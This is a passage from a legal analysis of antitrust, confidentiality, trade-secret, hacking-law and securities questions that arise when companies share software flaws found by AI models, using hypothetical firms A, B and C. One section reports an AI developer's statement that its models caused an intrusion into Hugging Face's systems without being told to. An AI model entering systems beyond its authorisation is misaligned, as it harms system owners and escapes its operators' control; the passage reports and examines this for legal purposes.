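| To ship the security fix on the same day | A safer product for customers | Rule of reason, if the agreement covers only this fix and ends with it |
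| To delay new products until both have fixed their flaws | Sales of the products themselves | Possibly per se illegal |

An embargo on details barely affects competition, because customers can't use the details to protect themselves until a patch exists, while attackers can use them at once. Shipping the fix together is harder to justify, because A could otherwise release first and advertise the fact, which competition normally encourages. The defence is that an early update from A would reveal a flaw that others still have. That defence weakens after day 30, when the maintainers have published the patch and an attacker no longer needs A's update to find the flaw. If A and B hold back their fixes any longer, they are mostly protecting each other from looking slow.

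An agreement between rivals to delay whole products looks like an agreement to limit output. Felstead thinks a court could readily treat a similar agreement, in which AI developers pause development after a model fails a safety test, as a restriction of output. Cross advises judges to be sceptical when competitors try to justify limits on output.

A and B should be able to say more than that a joint date protects the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, and one of the Chamber's experts thinks that decision arguably prevents agencies from offsetting harm to competition with benefits of another kind. A and B can argue that a joint date gives their own customers a better product, since software is worth more when attackers don't learn of its flaws before the fix is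 ready. Courts accept better quality as a competitive benefit.

It would be safer still for the library's maintainers to set the date and for each company to decide alone whether to follow it. Some risk would remain, because courts can infer an agreement between competitors from their separate dealings with a common partner. But a date the maintainers chose for technical reasons is easier to defend than one A and B negotiated.

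### A and B keep C out

Firm A may share a security finding with firm B and not firm C if it makes that choice alone. If A and B agree to keep the finding from C, their agreement could count as a boycott. Cross traces how the Supreme Court has narrowed the per se rule, under which courts condemn boycotts automatically. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), the Court condemned a retailer that had conspired with manufacturers and distributors to deny goods to the shop next door. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), it limited automatic condemnation mainly to companies that cut off a competitor from something it needs to compete. Such companies often dominate their market, and their conduct has no plausible efficiency justification.

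A and B would come closest to that pattern if they pressed the library's maintainers not to warn C before day 30. C depends on the maintainers for the component, and without an earlier warning its customers would be exposed when attackers began to work from the public patch. A private understanding between A and B not to pass on their own findings is less extreme, since C can still get the patch when everyone else does, and a court would probably judge it under the rule of reason.

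A and B might have a good reason to exclude C, for example if C had broken an earlier embargo. That reason would be more convincing if they had written down their conditions in advance and applied them to every firm, as the power industry's exchange promised to do. If C ships the same library, has kept past embargoes and is still excluded, a plaintiff could argue that A and B wanted C's product to look less secure.

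### The dispute over Project Glasswing

Anthropic's programme raises the question of exclusion on a much larger scale. Madhavi Singh, writing for the University of Chicago's ProMarket soon after the programme began, warns that it could violate section 1 in two ways. First, more than 40 powerful companies share technical data and good practice in private, which might align their behaviour in the market. Second, they have a model that others lack. Google, for example, can secure its browser with Mythos while smaller competitors can't, and those competitors may be easier to attack once the model is public.

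Singh's point about information exchange is the weaker of the two. An exchange can violate section 1 without an agreement on prices, as it did in the box makers' case. But Singh identifies no prices, output figures or product plans that the partners exchange, and no resulting harm to customers. In 2000 the Justice Department accepted an exchange of security practices and flaws, on condition that it excluded commercial information.

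The boycott argument deserves more attention, because Glasswing is selective and the 2000 exchange was open to the whole industry. But a boycott requires an agreement to exclude. If Anthropic alone chose the partners, it acted as a supplier choosing its customers. Singh writes of a collective decision to keep others out but offers no evidence that the partners made one. A message in which Google asked Anthropic to refuse a rival browser maker would strengthen the boycott argument, especially because Google and Anthropic also compete in AI models. Anthropic would then have to explain how its reason for restricting access, that attackers could use the model too, justified excluding that particular company.

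The Internet Governance Project, a research group that favours private, decentralised security work, wrote in June 2026 that "the legal roadblocks are a myth". It relies on the agencies' 2014 statement and argues that government-run exchanges fail because they don't deliver timely, useful information. Its reading of the law is sound for plain flaw reports. Singh cites no case in which a court ruled against companies for exchanging security information.

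The word "myth" is still too strong. The 2014 statement concerned legitimate sharing of threat information, which doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on release dates or on whom to leave out. It also responded to lawyers who were advising clients not to share, and that advice was itself an obstacle. The Internet Governance Project is closer to Singh on membership than its slogan suggests. It praises Glasswing's results but thinks this "club" needs to change how it governs itself.

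### Who can sue despite the agencies' statements

The 2014 statement describes how two federal agencies intend to use their own power to sue. It doesn't amend the Sherman Act, and a court can disagree with it. People and companies harmed by a violation can also sue under another federal statute, the Clayton Act, and if they win they normally recover three times their losses. An Exxon employee, not the government, brought the suit against the oil companies. States also have their own antitrust laws. Just Security notes that a statement about federal enforcement doesn't protect companies from private or state claims.

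Private plaintiffs also face limits. The American Antitrust Institute notes that a competitor can't sue merely because a collaboration made its rivals more efficient, so C would have no claim just because A's warning made B's software safer. C might have one if A and B had agreed to keep C exposed. The institute concludes that antitrust law doesn't deter useful collaborations, noting that they are common and seldom challenged. Its argument is more convincing on the risk of lawsuits than on whether firms are deterred. When A warns B, A takes on a small legal risk and B gets most of the benefit, so even a remote chance of an expensive suit may lead A's lawyers to say no.

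*Buist v. Anthropic* is a recent example of private plaintiffs suing without waiting for the antitrust agencies to act. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The case concerns an alleged limit on output, not the sharing of security flaws. The plaintiffs must show that the public statements reflected an agreement and not just similar opinions. In a suit over flaw sharing, emails would make the agreement easy to prove, but harm to competition would be much harder to show. The case was less than three months old in early December and is probably still in its opening stage, so it shows only that private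 plaintiffs are willing to sue.

### Review letters and registration

A company that wants more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, or the FTC for an advisory opinion. Just Security reports that these procedures often take months. A has 25 days between telling the maintainers about the library flaw and releasing the patch, so it could not get an answer in time. The procedure is also public. The department released the power industry's request with its reply, and a company would not want to describe an unpatched flaw in such a request.

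A letter makes more sense for a standing arrangement such as Athena or Glasswing, because its members can describe the rules without naming any flaw. Singh recommends one for Glasswing, to set limits on what the partners exchange, what they use the model for and how long their exclusive access lasts. The department can speed up its review, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic for companies cooperating to supply protective equipment and medicines. A favourable letter makes a federal case unlikely, but the department can still sue if the arrangement turns out to harm competition, and private plaintiffs can sue regardless.

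The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces companies' risk in private suits. Companies that notify the government of a qualifying joint venture are guaranteed that courts will apply the rule of reason to it. They pay actual rather than triple damages if they lose, and they can recover legal fees in some cases. Felstead notes that the act's definition of a joint venture includes testing and the exchange of research information, so a pool that searches shared code for flaws could plausibly qualify. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not cover a promise to delay products.

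According to Just Security, the act is probably not much use for urgent AI security work, because companies often have no time to set up a formal venture. This is less of a problem for a pool with written membership terms. The act doesn't help with A's email to B on day 6, because the two companies have no joint venture to register.

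## Confidentiality duties, contracts and terms of access

Even where antitrust law lets A warn B and C, A may have promised someone confidentiality, and CISA 2015 leaves such promises in force. The table shows the agreements most likely to restrict A.

| Agreement | Who can release A | Likely cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure agreement with B | B | A court order to stop, and damages |
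| Contract with A's customer | The customer | Damages, and perhaps the customer |
| Embargo with the maintainers | The maintainers | Exclusion from later embargoes |
| Membership of a pool | Whoever submitted the flaw, under the pool's rules | Expulsion, and perhaps damages |
| Bug-bounty rules | The company that runs the programme | The payment, and the company's promise not to sue |
| Terms of access to an AI model | The AI developer | Access to the model |

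### How each agreement applies to a flaw

Rivals often sign non-disclosure agreements when they connect their products or discuss a deal. The Common Paper Mutual NDA, a free standard form, is typical. The recipient may use confidential information only for the stated purpose and share it only with people who need it. These limits don't apply to information the recipient already knew, obtained properly from someone else, or developed without using the confidential material.

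For the library flaw, A can rely on that last exception, because its model searched public code. The exception is harder to apply to the flaw in B's product if B once gave A confidential technical documents. If A's model had access to all of A's files, it may have read those documents during the search, and A would then struggle to prove that it found the flaw independently. A needs a record of which files the model opened.

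Customer contracts can restrict sharing when a customer finds the flaw. Suppose a bank that uses A's software finds the library flaw and reports it to A. The contract probably makes the bank's security information confidential, so A would need the bank's consent before warning B and C. Many software contracts cap the supplier's liability but exempt breaches of confidence from the cap. A could therefore owe more for an unauthorised warning than for the defect.

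Many open-source embargoes are not contracts. The Linux kernel's security team is not a formal body and cannot enter non-disclosure agreements, according to the kernel's documentation. A company that breaks such an embargo risks damaging its reputation and being excluded from future embargoes, while users bear most of the harm. After the PHP embargo broke, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release, according to Greig.

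Commercial pools have written terms. When firm A submits a flaw to Athena, it chooses the audience and the embargo date. But if firm C submits the same flaw with a later date, the membership terms determine whether A may still discuss its own discovery. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* notes that contract terms or terms of use may also govern confidentiality in other private schemes.

Bug-bounty programmes pay outsiders who report flaws. Anthropic's programme, on the HackerOne platform, asks researchers not to tell any third party about a flaw, or even that they have found one, until the company confirms in writing. Anthropic supports eventual publication and describes the request as a matter of timing. But C counts as a third party even if it runs the same component. The request itself sets no deadline, though the rules also refer researchers to HackerOne's general guidelines. Under OpenAI's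 *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), the company generally stays out of bounty programmes when it reports flaws in other people's software, so it also avoids confidentiality rules like these.

Ordinary access to an AI model rarely restricts what A does with a finding, because the large developers' standard business terms have given customers ownership of the output. Restricted models come with more conditions. OpenAI grants access to the most permissive models in Daybreak, its security programme, based on the applicant's identity, intended use and capability. Saini reports that approved users may not extend that access to third-party or customer traffic. A could send B a finding from such a model but couldn't run B's searches through its own account.

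The Project Glasswing contract, whose confidentiality terms Anthropic loosened in May 2026, could also restrict sharing of the findings. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, objected in a letter to Anthropic that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" (Quartz, 2026). For a company that depends on a restricted model, the threat of losing access may be a stronger deterrent than any claim for damages.

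### Trade secrets and legal privilege

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that has economic value because others don't know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Unpublished source code usually qualifies. A description of a flaw in firm B's product can reveal some of that secret, because firm A may have to explain how the product checks passwords or include a few lines of reconstructed code. B might also argue that the flaw itself is a trade secret. That claim seems weaker, since the flaw is valuable mainly to people who want to attack B's customers.

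The act treats reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by taking it apart, as a proper way to learn a secret. So A isn't liable merely because its model worked out B's design from a lawfully obtained copy. A faces more risk if B supplied the code in confidence, or if a court reads a licence term against reverse engineering as a duty of secrecy. A court could order A to stop disclosing the information, compensate B for its losses and hand over A's own gains. If A acted wilfully and maliciously, the court could award up to twice that amount on top.

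The act also gives immunity to people who confidentially report a suspected violation of law to the government, but an ordinary software flaw isn't a violation. A can reduce the risk by adjusting how much detail it gives each firm. It can tell B everything, because B already owns the secret. If C uses B's product, C needs only the affected versions and a way to block the attack.

Legal privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from opponents in court. The company usually waives that privilege if it shows such a communication to a competitor, and a customer who later sues the company could then demand the communication.

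*Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, says CISA 2015's privilege protection helps competitors who exchange information, but that protection covers only what a company gives to the federal government. Some courts preserve privilege between companies that have a common legal interest, but a shared wish for safer software may look like a commercial interest.

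A has less to lose from waiving privilege than it might seem, because privilege never protects the underlying facts. Even technical reports written for lawyers may not be protected. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on its data breach, mainly because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. Morrison Foerster advises companies to use privilege where possible and to document why they share. A would have to write that record carefully, since an opponent may be able to obtain it too.

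### Testing a rival's product

B's licence is the most immediate problem for A's work on B's product. Many commercial licences forbid customers to decompile software (turn the shipped program back into readable code) or reverse engineer it in other ways. US courts have enforced such terms, as in *Bowers v. Baystate Technologies* (2003), where a federal appeals court upheld a claim against a company that had reverse engineered a competitor's software despite a licence ban.

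Vendors raise these terms with customers who look for flaws. In 2015 Oracle's chief security officer, Mary Ann Davidson, told customers in a blog post that analysing Oracle's code in this way breached their licences. Oracle quickly removed the post and distanced itself from it.

A's legal risk depends on what the model did to B's software. If the model only fed unusual inputs to the running program, A may have stayed within the licence. If it decompiled the program, which a model can now do with little human effort, A probably breached the licence, because licences typically ban decompiling. B could sue, and it could also end the licence, which would force A to replace software that its offices use.

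The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation or exceeds the access they have. It does not cover breaches of licence. B has a weak claim if A tested a copy on A's own machines, but if B hosts the product, the model may have entered parts of B's servers that were closed to A.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering files or other areas that are off limits to them, not by misusing information they were entitled to see. The Court left open whether a contract alone can put an area off limits. B can also bring a civil suit if its losses reach $5,000 in a year. The cost of responding to an intrusion counts towards that sum, and a short investigation by an outside security firm could easily exceed it.

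Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Encryption or a licence check in B's product could be such a lock. An exemption covers good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices, or on systems whose owner has agreed. It lapses unless the Librarian of Congress renews it every three years, and the current version runs until October 2027. The Copyright Office set a deadline of 28 September 2026 for written comments on petitions to renew exemptions, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from Disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for security researchers.

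The exemption lets a researcher bypass a lock but doesn't lift section 1201's separate ban on distributing tools made for that purpose. If A's model wrote a program that unlocks B's software, A could use it for its own research and describe the flaw it found, but sending the program to C would be risky.

### What the safe harbours cover

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, and in a way designed to avoid harm. The resulting information must be used primarily to make that class of product, or its users, safer. A person who looks for flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify.

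The word "solely" creates a risk for competitors. If A's security team tests B's service and A's sales team then uses the results against B, A's claim to good faith becomes much harder to believe. The policy also only instructs federal prosecutors, and the department can change it. It doesn't stop B from suing or bind state prosecutors.

Companies can fill part of this gap by promising not to sue. In January 2026 HackerOne introduced a voluntary framework of this kind for researchers who test AI systems (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). It would help A if B adopted it and the flaw were in B's AI product, but it was not written for people who use AI to test ordinary office software.

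State legislators haven't filled the gap either. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten bills on advanced AI and found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of them. The bills regulate AI developers rather than researchers, but they could still affect A indirectly. A Michigan bill, for example, would require large developers to plan for a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model". A developer with that duty might use its terms of access to block security work that resembles an attack.

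### When the report is also an admission

A flaw report normally explains how the finder confirmed the flaw. If an AI model tested it on a live system, the report may also be evidence of unauthorised access. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its models had caused an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor, told a Senate hearing that the published accounts would read like an indictment with a confession in it if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

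Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department official who helped develop its approach to good-faith research, told Johnson that he wouldn't bring a charge under the hacking law in such cases. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at the AI company had asked the model to break in. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer in private practice, thinks this defence weakens with each incident, because a company that has seen its models break in before can no longer claim ignorance.

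A is in a worse position than an AI developer whose test got out of control, since A deliberately pointed its model at B's product. If the product runs on B's servers, a careful report would give the time of the test, the account the model used and the data it reached. B needs those details to tell A's test from a real attack in its logs, but A's lawyers would want to remove them. The easiest solution is for A to ask B for permission before the search, or to confine the model to a copy of the product on a machine that can't connect to B's servers.

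### What the AI developers promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all published rules for reporting flaws they find in other people's software. Google's rules come from Project Zero, its team that searches for flaws. Silvanovich (2026) reports in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google's Project Zero |
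|---|---|---|---|
| Time before publication | 90 days; from 1 January 2027, 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for others | No fixed deadline | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 |
| Who hears first | The vendor or maintainer | The vendor or maintainer | The vendor or maintainer |
| Who else may hear before publication | An outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't reply; affected parties if a pattern spans many projects | Government agencies and emergency-response teams, even without the vendor's consent | The public, but only the names of the vendor and product |

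The shorter deadlines respond to rediscovery, in which different finders come across the same flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that this is increasingly common, so the company no longer expects a flaw to stay private for 90 days. Silvanovich also removes the 30 extra days that Project Zero used to allow after a patch, because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Anthropic still waits 30 days before publishing full technical details.

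If A adopted Anthropic's new timetable, it could publish a severe flaw in B's product on day 35, because it told B on day 5. But if A had also agreed to wait for B's written consent, publishing without it could breach that contract, since A's own policy can't release it from the agreement.

The deadlines are also flexible. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows extensions and describes most commitments as aims. Anthropic acknowledges that some severe flaws passed the 90-day limit without publication, and it has given their maintainers 30 more days. OpenAI states that its policy creates no contract or rights. A competitor that hears about a flaw late is therefore unlikely to be able to enforce either policy.

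None of the three commits to warning competitors that ship the same flawed component. Anthropic comes close when one pattern of flaw affects many projects, but A's library flaw is a single flaw in a single project. Under Anthropic's policy the maintainers would hear about it, but B and C might hear nothing until the patch. They would learn a little more under Google's approach. Since July 2025 Project Zero has named the affected vendor and product within about a week of its report, and Willis (2025) says that Big Sleep, Google's AI flaw finder, would try the same. C would learn that a fix for the library was coming but not what was wrong.

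OpenAI has proposed the most generous treatment. After the PHP flaws, it published a five-stage plan for serious flaws in widely used software, described in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026). Once the maintainers and researchers have confirmed a flaw and built a fix, some affected organisations would get early notice. Selection would depend on how far an organisation protects others, how much time it needs and whether it can handle sensitive information. Comparable organisations would face the same criteria, and the maintainers would make the final decision. If A received early notice because it distributes the library, C would have a good argument for the same treatment.

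Competitors do report flaws in each other's products. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists several flaws that Google reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. OpenAI has found two flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Google has fixed one, and the other is still under coordinated disclosure. These companies are large and have their own security teams and lawyers, so a smaller company might find it harder to make such reports.

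### Why partners ask for secrecy

The firms bound by confidentiality terms sometimes ask for them. An Anthropic spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal* that Glasswing's partners had originally requested theirs, Tech Brew reports. They had good reason to, because attackers could exploit a list of unfixed flaws. Anthropic's public count implies that about 4,460 of the flaws it had reported remained unpatched in early November, though some of those may be false alarms. OpenAI wrote in its five-stage plan that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability".

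Anthropic discloses that a finding exists without revealing its content by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of it. Its public ledger had 7,349 entries in early November, each the fingerprint of one finding. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check them against the fingerprint, which lets Anthropic prove what it knew and when. Nobody can work out the flaw from the fingerprint alone, so the ledger doesn't help C, which can't tell whether any entry concerns its own software.

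The case for secrecy weakens over time as it becomes more likely that an attacker has found the same flaw. Silvanovich nevertheless chose to shorten Google's deadline in stages. Vendors had warned that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. They also feared that engineers would fix flaws reported by Google before more serious ones, or would give up on deadlines they couldn't meet.

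These arguments support keeping details from the public for a limited time, but they are weaker reasons to keep B and C uninformed, since both ship the library and can use the warning to prepare their own updates. A contract could let A warn any company that ships the affected component and accepts the same embargo. These conditions would limit the added risk of a leak, and A wouldn't have to ask for consent while the maintainers were still writing the patch.

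## What a company that knows of a flaw owes investors and customers

A emails B on day 5 about a flaw in B's product. CISA 2015 creates no duty to act on a warning, but other laws do. If thieves use the flaw on day 60, a customer who sues will find the dated email in B's files and ask what B did in the 55 days after receiving it. If A had not sent the email, the customer would have had to prove that B should have found the flaw itself, which is much harder.

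B can't avoid these duties by leaving the email unread. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its responsible employees know, and negligence law also covers what a careful company would have found out. A has the same duties for the library flaw, because it also ships the library and its engineers confirmed the flaw before anyone at B had heard of it.

### When a flaw is material information

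If B's shares trade publicly, its duties to investors depend mostly on whether the flaw is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would think it important when buying or selling. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that courts should judge whether an event that may never happen is material by weighing its probability against the size of its effect.

Suppose attackers have a one-in-twenty chance of exploiting B's flaw before the fix, and an attack would cut B's market value by 10%. The expected loss is 0.5%, about an ordinary day's movement in the share price. If the chance were one in two, the expected loss would be 5%, and most investors would want to know. Courts don't apply this arithmetic mechanically. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has refused to set a numerical threshold for security incidents, because damage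 to a company's reputation can be material even when nobody can quantify it.

Large software companies fix dozens of flaws every month and their share prices hardly react, so a single flaw is usually immaterial, though a backlog may be material. If A sent B reports of 200 confirmed severe flaws that A's model had found, and B could fix only ten a month, investors might reasonably care about the queue even if no single flaw mattered to them.

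### Form 8-K and Regulation FD

US public companies use Form 8-K to report important events between their regular reports. Item 1.05, which the SEC (2023) added, requires a company to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay". An incident is an "unauthorized occurrence" that jeopardises the company's information systems or the data in them. A flaw that nobody has exploited is not an occurrence, so A's email doesn't start the four-day period.

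If A's model reached data on B's servers during the test, the test itself could be an incident, since the SEC counts accidental exposure as unauthorised, though it would seldom be material. If attackers exploit B's product on a customer's machines, the customer may have to file a Form 8-K while B does not, because the definition of an incident covers systems that a company owns or uses. B must still describe in its annual report any risks from cybersecurity threats that are reasonably likely to affect it materially, and the SEC's definition of a threat includes attacks that haven't happened yet.

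During the rulemaking, one commenter warned that Item 1.05 could chill sharing, because companies would fear that anything they told each other might later be used to question their disclosure decisions. The SEC replied that a company may alert similar companies immediately after discovering an incident, before it has decided whether the incident is material, and that the alert doesn't in itself amount to such a decision. The reply settles the legal point but doesn't remove the practical worry, since an email alerting another company would still show what the sender believed on the day it was sent.

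Under Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), a company that gives material nonpublic information about itself to brokers, investment advisers, funds or shareholders likely to trade on it must also publish that information, according to the eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*. Most flaw warnings fall outside the rule. When A emails B about a flaw in B's product, the information is about B, and A isn't acting for B. When A tells B about the library flaw, A does reveal something about its own product, but to security engineers rather than market professionals.

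Gerding (2024) wrote in *Selective Disclosure of Information Regarding Cybersecurity Incidents* that companies may privately discuss a material incident with vendors, customers and other companies at risk from the same attacker. He was running the SEC division that oversees company disclosure at the time, but his statement has no legal force. Although it concerns incidents, its reasoning applies at least as well to flaws.

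Sharing a flaw through a pool requires more care. Athena's members include JPMorganChase, whose group contains brokers and investment advisers, so a member that submits a serious flaw in its own product may be disclosing it to people covered by Regulation FD. The rule has an exception for recipients who expressly agree to keep the information confidential, and the SEC's staff have confirmed that they needn't also promise not to trade. A signed embargo is therefore enough, but an informal understanding among engineers might not be.

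The SEC appears to have left both rules unchanged in 2025 and 2026. In April 2026 five financial trade associations asked it to either rescind Item 1.05 or narrow it and add a safe harbour (Gharia, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*, 2026). SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) sought the same relief for foreign companies listed in the United States, which follow parallel rules. The disclosure changes the SEC proposed in November concern executives' pay (*Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform*, 2026).

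### Statements that a flaw makes misleading

Companies have no general duty to tell investors everything material, but the SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibits them from leaving out a fact when the omission makes something they have said misleading. The leading case on software flaws is the Ninth Circuit's *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021), in which investors sued Google's parent company.

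According to the complaint, Google discovered in spring 2018 that a bug in its social network, Google+, had let outside developers read private profile data for three years. Google kept only two weeks of logs. From these it could estimate that the bug had exposed hundreds of thousands of users, but it couldn't tell who had misused the data. An internal memo warned that disclosure would bring "immediate regulatory interest". Google fixed the bug and did not disclose it. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that its risk factors, the section of a filing that lists what could go wrong, had not materially changed. When the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story in October, Alphabet's shares fell by about $75 over three days.

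The appeals court ruled that the investors could proceed, because a warning that something "could" happen may mislead people if it has already happened. It rejected Alphabet's argument that fixing the bug had cured the omission. Google's business depended on trust, and a bug that went unnoticed for three years suggested wider problems with its security. The court threw out claims over ten other statements, mostly because they were vague assurances about privacy that no investor would rely on.

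The ruling depended on what Alphabet had told investors and on the scale of the exposure, so Alphabet overstated it when it objected that every public company would now have to disclose old problems it had already repaired. The court decided only whether the complaint could proceed, and no jury heard the evidence because Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. Courts elsewhere may rule differently. The Supreme Court took up a similar case against Facebook in 2024 but dismissed it without deciding the question.

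Suppose B files a quarterly report on day 40 which warns that researchers "could" find serious flaws in its products. That wording is a little awkward, because A emailed B about such a flaw five weeks earlier. But B knows of no stolen data, and its position is much better than Alphabet's. Its position quickly gets worse if its logs show that somebody has used the flaw. B can easily fix the wording by saying that it regularly receives reports of serious flaws and that attackers may exploit some before it fixes them, which is true and reveals nothing useful to attackers.

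A company can be sued for fraud if its public claims about security contradict what it knows privately, as the SolarWinds case shows. Russian state hackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software, in an attack that became public in December 2020. In 2023 the SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, alleging that their public statements about security didn't match what they knew internally. In 2024 the judge dismissed most of the case, including the claims about the company's internal controls and its first filings on the attack. The surviving fraud claims centred on a "Security Statement" on the company's website, according to Perkins Coie's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*.

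The parties agreed in principle to settle in July 2025, but no settlement followed. In November the SEC dropped the remaining claims for good, on the sole condition that the defendants waive any claims against the government (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *SolarWinds Dismissed*, 2025). In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC attributed the decision to "the exercise of its discretion" and said it didn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases. The dismissal lowers B's risk of a federal case, but shareholders can still sue, and SolarWinds had already paid $26 million to settle with its shareholders.

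Security chiefs had feared that the SEC's approach would discourage them from writing down weaknesses at all, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. By that reasoning, A's email is riskier for B than an internal memo, because B didn't choose its wording and A keeps a copy.

An earlier case is closer to B's position. In 2021 the title insurer First American paid the SEC a penalty of about $488,000. Its security staff had found a flaw in January 2019 that exposed customers' documents, and it was still unfixed when a journalist reported the exposure that May. The executives who wrote the company's public response didn't know about the earlier finding. The SEC faulted the company for having no reliable way to get such information to the people who speak for it. The SolarWinds judge later rejected a similar claim on different facts, so it's unclear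 how far the duty extends. B's simplest protection is to make sure that A's email gets from the security team to whoever signs the quarterly report.

### Trading on an unpublished flaw

Directors, officers and employees who know material nonpublic information about their company must not trade its shares. The SEC (2018) has warned that a significant security incident may be such information. According to the SEC's charges over the 2017 Equifax breach, an information chief worked out that his company was the victim, exercised all his vested share options and sold the shares, avoiding more than $117,000 in losses (Moore & Van Allen, *SEC Releases Interpretive Guidance on Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures*).

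Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, sold about $39 million of Intel shares on 29 November 2017, while the company knew of unpublished processor flaws. Google had told Intel in June about the flaws, later named Spectre and Meltdown, and the industry kept them under embargo until January 2018. Krzanich kept only the number of shares that company policy required him to hold. Intel said that the sale was unrelated to the flaws and followed a trading plan, an arrangement that can protect an insider who sets it up before learning anything material. But Krzanich had adopted the plan on 30 October, nearly five months after Google's report. The SEC never brought a public case, and the flaws may not have been material, since Intel's shares fell only about 3% on the day the news spread. Under rules the SEC adopted in 2022, he would have had to wait at least 90 days after adopting the plan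 before selling.

People outside the company may be free to trade on a flaw they discover. In 2016 the research firm MedSec found flaws in pacemakers and related equipment made by St. Jude Medical, and took them to the investment firm Muddy Waters without telling the manufacturer. Muddy Waters bet against St. Jude's shares, with MedSec's pay depending on the profits, and published the findings on 25 August. The shares fell about 5% that day. St. Jude sued for defamation and academic researchers disputed part of the evidence, but the US Food and Drug Administration confirmed in January 2017 that attackers could exploit the device that connects the implants to the internet. The trading was probably not insider trading, because the flaws were worked out from the equipment itself and neither firm owed St. Jude a duty of confidence.

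Until A promises B secrecy, it is in MedSec's position and could probably bet against B's shares without breaking insider-trading law, though doing so would defeat any claim to the cybersecurity purpose that CISA 2015 requires. After the promise, trading on the flaw could be a fraud on B. The same reasoning applies to an engineer at B who learns from A, under embargo, that C's product is badly exposed and sells C's shares. Lawyers have disagreed about whether a promise of confidentiality alone rules out trading, so an embargo agreement should include an explicit promise not to trade, even though Regulation FD doesn't require one.

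### What B owes its customers

B's customers have a contract with it, usually a software licence that disclaims warranties and caps damages. Suing for negligence is difficult too, because many US courts don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. Strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of carelessness, generally covers injury and damage to property, so it matters much more for pacemakers than for office software. On the whole, a licence protects B well from claims over a flaw B didn't know about.

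Knowing of a flaw weakens the protection of a liability cap, because courts often refuse to enforce a cap against gross negligence, roughly a reckless disregard of an obvious risk. A company that has a reproducible report of a severe flaw and does nothing for months is much easier to describe as grossly negligent than one that never looked. Many states also recognise a duty to warn after a sale, when the seller learns of a serious danger and can reach the people at risk. For B, that knowledge dates from a specific day.

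B risks liability if it releases A's suggested patch untested on day 6, as well as if it waits until day 90. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta Air Lines pursue a gross negligence claim against the company over inadequate testing. Negligence law requires reasonable care, which leaves B time to test the patch, and B's records of that testing would be its best defence.

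Regulators have gone after companies that knew of a flaw and failed to fix it. In March 2017 the US government warned Equifax, a credit-reporting company, about a flaw in an open-source component. Equifax's security team ordered staff to patch it within 48 hours, but nobody checked that they had. Thieves took the data of about 147 million people, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay at least $575 million to the FTC, another federal agency and the states. The order made Equifax look worse because it showed that the company knew of the flaw and thought it should be patched within 48 hours.

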